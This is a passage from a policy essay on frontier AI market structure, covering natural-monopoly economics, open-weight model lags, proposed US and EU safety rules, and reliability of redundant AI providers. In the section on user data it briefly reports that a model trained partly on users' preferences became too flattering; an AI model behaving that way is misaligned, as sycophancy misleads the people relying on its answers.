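Reid and colleagues describe ways for organizations to build shared infrastructure, including registries that identify agents, common records of what agents do and systems for tracking their reputations. They do not recommend particular policies or a central operator. Internet networks use similar infrastructure when they check signed records before accepting a route.

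## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Twenty hospitals could buy their ordering agents from twenty companies and still depend on one underlying model. How likely that is depends partly on how many companies can afford to develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If one company could supply everyone more cheaply than several could, AI might end up with a single supplier even if having one didn't improve safety.

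### The case for a single supplier

In 2022, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that AI has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive but each answer is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as more people use the model. Narechania and Sitaraman later added that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology changes quickly.

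Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models and suggested that governments might need to regulate their developers like public utilities. They expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. A revised version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describes several other advantages that could help a leader stay ahead:

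- User data: A popular product collects more conversations, which its developer can use to improve the model and attract more users.
- Other data: 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, so a newcomer may not be able to gather text that the first developers used freely.
- Talent: Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for advanced work, so newcomers have to pay extra to hire them.
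- Computing power: Chips are scarce, and large cloud companies have invested in some developers and supply them with computing power.
- Faster research: A developer can use its best model to help build the next one, which may increase its lead.

### Competition after GPT-4

When Vipra and Korinek wrote the first version of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and in their revision they described the competition as fierce.

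The leading models were also very close in quality. The LMSYS leaderboard asks people to compare two models' answers and gives each model a rating. A model rated Δ points above another should win a comparison with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so people would prefer OpenAI's answer to Google's only about 55% of the time. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months.

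Sales were much less evenly divided. OpenAI's models, including their use in Microsoft products, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Users tend to stay with a product they know, so a rival can match a model's quality without winning many of its customers.

Korinek and Vipra still worried about monopoly, because spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market was growing too, and they could not say whether it would grow faster than training costs.

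### How many developers can the market support?

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small compared with the market for AI. In their example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in over $10 billion. Revenue of exactly $10 billion would leave $5 billion after running costs, enough for five developers to each train their own $1 billion model.

The answer changes quickly if costs and sales grow at different rates. Suppose training costs triple every year for three years, to $27 billion. If the money left to pay for training doubles each year, it reaches $40 billion, enough for only one developer. If it quadruples each year, it reaches $320 billion, enough for eleven.

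In the original example, one developer could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion. AI therefore meets the cost condition for a natural monopoly, at least if the models are identical, but the second developer raises the total cost by only about 17%. Goldstein and Salib accept that duplicate investment can waste some money, but argue that the benefits of competition outweigh the waste.

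Their comparison with a ping pong ball factory is less convincing. They point out that once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. But an AI developer whose servers are full needs only more servers to run more copies of its model, while a second developer also has to pay for training.

Differences between products are a better reason to expect several developers to survive. One model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and some customers pay for both. In a 2022 article, Narechania also accepted that different products could coexist in a market with these costs.

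Training costs may also have grown more slowly than many people expected. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought existing trends could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

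Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Performing 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, not much more than the $100 million OpenAI reportedly spent to train GPT-4.

However, the final training run is only part of a developer's fixed cost, which also includes salaries, experiments and failed runs. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money overall, and think the likely reason is heavy investment in research and growth. If developers need that investment to stay at the frontier, it belongs in the fixed cost, and the market can support fewer developers than the $1 billion figure suggests.

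### How quickly can followers catch up?

Goldstein and Salib's main reply to the monopoly argument is that a company can train a model as good as the leader's about six months later at far lower cost. Their example is V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in late 2024. It was much better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 cost. This figure excludes DeepSeek's research costs, although other developers can now use the methods it published.

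But V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, not six. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. If a model costs C to train today, a follower could match it after t months for

C × 2^(−t/8)

The follower saves about 23% by waiting three months and 41% by waiting six. A $1 billion model would still cost almost $600 million after six months. At this rate, the cost would take nearly three years to fall to a twentieth of the original.

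Their other explanation is that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the computing used to train it. The exponent is about 0.05, so a developer that uses a tenth as much computing gets a loss about 12% higher. A much cheaper model can therefore come fairly close to the leader, but not equal it. Even a small difference in loss could matter a great deal, though, if only the better model can finish a difficult task.

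Kaplan explains that loss also covers only the first stage of training, not the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Goldstein and Salib consider the later stage the most important source of progress today, so the older power law may not predict how cheaply a follower can catch up.

Some followers also save money by training on another model's answers, as the developers of an early model called Alpaca did. This may help explain why followers can stay close to a leader even when copying its whole training process would be expensive.

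### The open-weight lag

The best evidence on how far followers lag comes from open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) identified when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

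These figures increase by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, so as a paid service it was about 52 days behind. Raschka also points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

Other estimates differ somewhat. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an earlier estimate. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, finds across 17 tests that open models lag by about four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public tests, so the private results may better predict how models perform on unfamiliar work.

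The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on which open model is chosen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3, Goldstein and Salib's main example, almost ten months behind the first closed model at its level. The smallest lag it reports for any open model is just over two months.

Overall, the evidence supports the claim that followers catch up within months, but not that they do so cheaply. It also contradicts the stronger claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) that open models have already reached frontier performance. A lag of several months may not matter for summarizing documents, but it may be decisive for customers who need the best model available.

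### Does a lead grow on its own?

A short lag today would be less reassuring if leaders could gradually pull away. The older argument was that they could, because a popular product collects more user data and so improves faster. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage no longer matters much, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely.

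For this, developers need good problems and simulated environments more than they need users. Too much user data can even do harm. In 2025, OpenAI trained a model partly on users' preferences and found that it had become too flattering.

Korinek and Vipra also thought user data was not the main source of improvement, so the two sides disagree less about it than they appear to. They cite research by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company with less data can catch up if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

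But simulated environments are also expensive to build, and a developer can reuse them for many models. They therefore add to the fixed costs that favor a large developer, even though they weaken the argument from user data. User data could become important again for work that is hard to simulate. Goldstein and Salib give the example of an electrician's job, which a model might have to learn by watching video and directing a person.

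The research advantage could be harder to overcome. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, mainly to keep other developers from benefiting from it, so it evidently thinks it knows useful things that its rivals don't.

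Using AI to speed up research does not necessarily widen a developer's lead, because rivals can do the same. In Raschka's figures, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and its successor was 64 days behind in November. These figures do not suggest a growing lead, although the average lag measured by Epoch AI rose over a similar period.

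A lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. If the industry now advances twice as fast as before, a developer three months behind is missing as much progress as one six months behind used to. Customers care about the gap in ability, so followers would have to keep shortening their lag to stay equally competitive.

### Prices and the number of rivals

Prices have fallen a long way. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), while its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 in August 2025. Two developers' blogs give more recent prices, Bochinski's *The Kimi K3 Moment* (2026) for July and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) for October.

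| Model | Date | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's top model | July 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | $3 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | $4 | $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | $2 | $10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | $2 | $10 |

Moonshot's price for its best model fell by a third in three months. But Anthropic's top model cost as much per input token in July 2026 as o3 once did. The price of a given level of ability seems to fall quickly, while customers who want the best model may still pay a high price. This fits Goldstein and Salib's view that a developer can charge extra only until followers catch up.

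In October, the best models from Anthropic, Moonshot, OpenAI and Google scored within five points of one another on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 55 and the best OpenAI and Google models with 53. Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi had models a little further behind (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). According to the newsletter Interconnects, there are four substantial providers of closed models but a far more crowded field of open ones.

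Frontier AI is clearly not a monopoly today, but current prices and the number of rivals don't rule one out later. A price war can come before a monopoly, and Korinek and Vipra found signs of a price war in 2024, when some prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They compare AI to earlier digital platforms, many of which competed fiercely for years before one or a few survivors began to earn large profits.

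Lasting profits would be better evidence. If developers can pay for research and training out of sales while rivals keep entering, the market can probably support several developers. If most depend on new investment to cover their losses, their number could fall quickly when investors stop funding them.

Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power could be useful because it rewards innovation. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, which finds that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to motivate them but can still profit from new products. Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to develop and earns its developer an extra $300 million a month until competitors catch up. A three-month lead would bring in $900 million, less than the development cost, while a six-month lead would bring in $1.8 billion.

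If followers catch up too quickly, developers may stop paying for the most expensive advances, or only the richest may continue. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the industry may be close to the best balance, but they do not measure it. Korinek and Vipra warn that developers racing to innovate may neglect safety research, although a monopoly would bring its own dangers.

### Chips and cloud computing

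Even if many companies can develop frontier models, they may all depend on a few suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data center graphics processors. Cloud computing is less concentrated, but three companies receive most of the spending. Goldstein and Salib, who study the market for models separately, agree that the chip and cloud markets both look more concentrated.

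Competition between AI developers does not remove a chip supplier's market power. Suppose a batch of answers costs a developer 10 cents to produce, including 7 cents for chips. Four developers compete until they charge customers about 10 cents and make almost no profit. If the chips cost their only supplier 2 cents to make, half of the customer's 10 cents still goes to the supplier's markup. A second chip supplier might reduce that markup.

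Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four enormous AI companies keep only 1% of their revenue as profit. They acknowledge that a dominant company elsewhere in the supply chain could take much of the remaining gain, but they do not think such dominance is certain to last, because AMD, Intel and Google are challenging Nvidia.

A shortage of computing power can also limit a follower that has already built a good model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it could not keep up with demand. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers, but those companies need chips too. This is one reason open models may be an imperfect substitute for other competition, as Narechania and Sitaraman argue.

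The largest developers and cloud companies also have close financial ties. According to Grogan, Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. The developers spend much of their money on computing power from the same companies. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and also developing competing models, so Korinek and Vipra worried that it could use its position to weaken OpenAI.

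Goldstein and Salib reply that these investors do not own the developers outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI are often in conflict. A company that owns several layers may also charge less, since it does not have to pay another company's markup. But a cloud company can have power over a developer without owning it. Controlling computing power that the developer cannot easily find elsewhere may be enough.

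Studying models alone cannot show whether a few companies will control AI, because ten developers could all depend on one chip supplier.

### What a costly safety rule would add

Safety rules could make AI more like a natural monopoly if complying with them costs every developer about the same amount, however much it sells. Documentation, security audits and close outside supervision could all have costs of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. A small developer would need to give evaluators about the same access, but would have fewer sales to pay for the work.

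Suppose a rule costs each developer $50 million a year. This adds 5% to the costs of a leader that spends $1 billion on training, but raises the costs of a follower that spends $5 million elevenfold, to $55 million. If the follower expects to earn $40 million after paying to run its model, the rule turns its profit into a loss. Real followers also spend money on research and staff, so their costs would rise by a smaller proportion than in this example, but still by a much larger one than the leader's.

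The rule would therefore weaken the best argument against natural monopoly, that followers can compete without spending as much as the leader. The cost would be especially hard on developers that give their models away, because they may have few sales to spread it over. Korinek and Vipra expect the European Union's AI Act to burden small companies more than large ones for similar reasons, but they add that its transparency requirements could help newcomers by showing them what established models can do.

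Exempting followers would protect competition, but it could defeat the purpose of the rule, because a follower may match a dangerous frontier model's abilities within a few months. An exemption based on training compute could also cover frontier models themselves. By Kaplan's account, exempting models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have left out most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier.

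Regulators could instead reduce the fixed cost by funding the most expensive tests from a charge on developers' revenue. At a 5% charge, a follower with sales of $60 million would pay $3 million instead of $50 million. A shared testing body could also develop each test once, so developers would not each have to create their own.

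## Is safety already bringing frontier AI under central control?

By December 2026, safety concerns had led to new rules for frontier AI in the United States and Europe, and to at least one government order that forced a company to suspend access to its models. Neither the United States nor the European Union had put frontier models under a single owner or operator. People who want AI run as a utility would often go further than these measures, but many of them worry more about market power than about safety.

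### Who wants AI to be a utility, and why?

Ganesh Sitaraman's case for utility-style regulation of AI is mostly about market power. Sitaraman wants policymakers to decide which layers of the AI industry need regulation and which utility tools suit each one, such as separating cloud companies from businesses in the layers above them. Sitaraman lists the traditional goals of utility law, including building infrastructure, preventing high prices and favoritism, giving everyone access and limiting oligarchy. Reliable service is the goal closest to safety, but even a perfectly reliable model could help someone build a weapon.

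Jacobin's 2025 essay *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* proposes a form of control over AI, which Sam Altman's comparison of AI to electricity and water does not. Its argument starts with safety. It cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and evidence that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus could help users find nuclear-grade uranium. The essay is also about livelihoods, and calls for a public jobs program for workers whom AI displaces.

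Utilities such as electricity companies have to serve anyone who pays. That duty is poorly suited to these dangers, because a developer whose model can help make a pathogen should turn some customers away. A law could add exceptions, but then the exceptions would be protecting the public, rather than the duty itself.

While running in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, Abdul El-Sayed called for both public ownership and utility regulation of AI. He argued that no other industry could change the social contract so deeply or "cause human demise" to the same degree (Gibbons, 2026, *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump had also shown interest in public ownership. A public stake could spread AI's profits more widely, but it would not by itself make a model safer, and a government that earned money from a model might be slower to suspend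 it.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new federal agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection. This would centralize rule-making without putting AI under a single owner.

### What the Trump administration has done

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) explains that earlier drafts would have given the government access to certain models 90 days before release. The final order shortened that period to 30 days and expressly rejected mandatory licensing. It also created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that companies can choose to work with, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for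 advanced AI* (2026).

The same month, however, Anthropic had to temporarily shut off its newest models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on national security grounds. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

This is the clearest American example of security concerns leading to central gatekeeping. It also shows that a government can act as gatekeeper without a licensing law. But a developer could not look up in advance what it had to prove to get its model back on sale. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

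States have written most of the binding American rules on frontier AI safety. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois will soon require independent audits, and California will oversee organizations that verify AI risks. Rule-making is therefore split among several states, though some of the main federal bills would replace some of their rules.

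### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal plan. The bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers have more duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

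| Developer | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit each year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessments |

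A new under secretary of commerce would write the detailed rules and license private evaluators. Developers could normally release models without the government's permission.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, an evaluator can lose its license if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough. It can keep the license if it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict, even though the developers they assess hire them. But the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful.

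The evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Evaluators would probably struggle to tell a 1% chance from a 10% chance. The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a useful enough model could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster.

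In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related objection to a proposed federal framework. It pointed out that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyber and biological weapons. Under the framework, a government center would develop the methods later, with the companies it was evaluating. Those companies know the most about their models, but they could also influence the tests they have to pass.

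The FRONTIER Act would make the government a direct gatekeeper for models only in an emergency:

1. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
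3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

The secretary, a political appointee, must consult the under secretary but would make the final decision alone. A developer that broke an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, but it could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded.

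Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That might prevent a repeat of June's informal bargaining, but officials could still try to rely on other national security grounds.

### Competing federal proposals

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. Apart from the FRONTIER Act, they differ mostly in who could stop a model and when.

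| Proposal | Who decides | On what test | Kind of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | A Commerce Department center, which licenses evaluators | Whether a developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risk enough | Rule-making, with gatekeeping for evaluators | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Whether a model is unsafe to release | Rule-making and gatekeeping | No text published by mid-September 2026 |
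| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Government testing before release, above a computing threshold | Gatekeeping | Introduced in 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | The federal government | Whether a model poses a serious and immediate danger | Rule-making, with gatekeeping in emergencies | Outline, November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Whether there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Gatekeeping in emergencies | Leaked in October 2026 |

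The Great American AI Act was an earlier and broader proposal from Obernolte and Trahan. It relied on fines and injunctions and had no emergency power to suspend models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, added that power. So the main House proposal moved toward gatekeeping over the summer, though it also dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers.

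Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over an AI safety bill. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). But the senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and the talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

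Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the most systematic gatekeeping in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the most powerful developers to submit their models for government testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This resembles the FAA's certification of aircraft, though requiring developers to take part in testing is weaker than requiring their models to pass. The two senators were pressing for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

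Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act in November. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on its wording (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill would limit the government the most. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

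Whether a suspension order takes effect before or after court review could matter a great deal. If a model is helping attackers break into hospitals and the order must wait two weeks for a court, the attacks continue in the meantime. But a mistaken suspension is expensive. If a new model earns its developer an extra $300 million a month until competitors catch up, a 45-day suspension costs about $450 million. The FRONTIER Act accepts more risk of mistaken suspensions, while Anthropic's draft accepts more risk of delay. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that choice, having lost access to its own market in June.

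### The European Union's rules

The European Union has gone further than Congress in making a single set of binding rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for AI used in infrastructure and for general-purpose models.

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One example is software that monitors water pressure. The developer must manage the system's risks, keep records, make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organization using it must assign trained people to oversee it. A tool that only forecasts electricity demand would probably fall outside these rules, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

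These requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but European lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, because technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. Even then, developers of infrastructure systems will generally check their own compliance and national authorities will enforce the rules, with no central European body approving or operating each system.

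Control over general-purpose models is more centralized. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk." Its developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties for all 27 member countries, and since August 2026 it has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission therefore combines rule-making with a reserve power of gatekeeping, much as the secretary of commerce would under the FRONTIER Act.

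The European threshold is a tenth of the American one. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the Commission's rules but outside the FRONTIER Act. The difference could matter because some of Anthropic's 2026 frontier models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

### AI companies as gatekeepers

AI companies have also chosen to restrict dangerous models. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen large organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could then look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program checks the identity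 of security workers before giving them models with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

Each company controls access only to its own models, so control is private and split among several firms. Someone Anthropic turns away may be able to get a similar model from OpenAI. The restrictions also lose much of their effect once a less careful developer catches up. If that takes a few months, defenders have that long to repair their systems.

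The safety case for these restrictions is much better than AT&T's case against the Hush-A-Phone, which had not damaged the telephone network. But like AT&T, the company that judges the danger has a commercial interest in the result. It can reward important customers with early access and keep rivals from studying its best model. The partners benefit too, because they can secure their products months before smaller competitors, which have nobody to appeal to if they get no access.

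The Great American AI Act draft would partly address this by requiring large developers to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to their models for security work. This is a narrow version of a utility's duty to serve. Because the law would define who qualifies, developers would not have to sell a dangerous model to everyone.

### Do these rules favor large companies?

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the companies that already have licenses. Leading developers can more easily afford the fixed cost of tests and audits, and they have the most influence over what the tests measure. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, and critics soon accused leading developers of trying to shut out competitors.

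In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, revived this suspicion by proposing an industry regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. We would expect established companies to ask for regulation if it served their interests. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, so the largest companies do not all see an advantage in it.

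FINRA is also a weaker precedent for self-regulation than it seems. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that it enforces federal securities laws under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. The advocacy group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that supervision. An AI equivalent without a public agency above it could let the leading developers write the rules for their competitors.

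Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its thresholds protect small companies. The sponsors describe a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill covers only a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

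The thresholds seem to answer much of the objection about cost. A developer that has spent $900 million over three years would not need an annual audit. A developer counts as very large only if it has spent at least $10 billion in that time. Paying an evaluator $50 million a year would add $150 million over the three years, or at most 1.5% of its development spending. Evaluators could still become a bottleneck if the government licensed only a few of them, and the bill would require Congress's auditors to report on the market for evaluators every year.

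But the same thresholds leave gaps in safety. A developer moves up a tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A developer that had raised and spent $12 billion but had no product to sell would not need a safety framework, an audit or an evaluator, however capable its model was. The emergency power does not cover models below 10²⁶ operations.

The gap is also likely to grow, because the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every eight months, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ after 16 months, and any further improvement would put it outside the law. Congress could avoid this problem and still protect small developers from routine costs by applying the emergency power to any model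 that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever its size.

The bill could also help large companies by barring states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. A single national standard spares developers of every size the cost of following several sets of rules. But if the largest companies captured the federal regulator, states would have less power to correct the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the override of state laws and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

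The group's president, Brad Carson, had already objected to the Great American AI Act's three-year override of state AI laws. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), he argues that it would turn the current floor on those laws into a federal ceiling. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would instead set national minimum requirements and leave states free to adopt stronger ones.

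## Does central control remove single points of failure or create them?

A regulator that can suspend a dangerous model everywhere can stop the harm quickly, but everyone who depends on that model loses it at the same time. A fault at a company that runs one model for thousands of hospitals would have a similar effect. The damage depends on whether users have an alternative that still works.

### When a second provider helps

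Suppose a hospital's AI provider has a 0.01 chance of being down on a given day. If the hospital can switch to a second, equally reliable provider that fails independently, the chance that both are down is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Real providers often share a cloud platform, a software component or a power supply. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has to allow for the same problem with backup pumps and generators. Its handbook for risk analysts describes a simple method, the beta-factor model, which splits the probability that a component fails, Q, into two parts:

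Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the share of failures whose cause disables every component at once. The remaining failures affect one component alone. The chance that two providers both fail is then about

((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the chance that both providers fail together is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the chance for two independent providers, but still about a ninth of the chance for a single provider.

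| Share of failures with a common cause | One provider fails | Two both fail | Three all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |

Once a tenth of failures are shared, a third provider hardly helps. Cutting the shared failures from 10% to 5% does much more.

The model assumes that all providers are equally reliable, that a common cause always disables all of them, and that their other failures are independent. The calculation also assumes that one working provider is enough and that customers can switch to it immediately. Nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which allow for causes that disable only some components. In such a model, if half of the shared failures that hit a provider disabled only one of the other two, the chance of losing all three would be about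 0.0005 instead of 0.0010. The NRC considers the simple version useful when data are scarce, as they are for AI. Nobody has a reliable estimate of β for AI providers, so the value of one tenth is only an illustration.

Using different designs does not remove every common cause of failure. The Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee had some backup water pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by a steam turbine. In 1998, the packing used as a seal failed in both kinds of pump.

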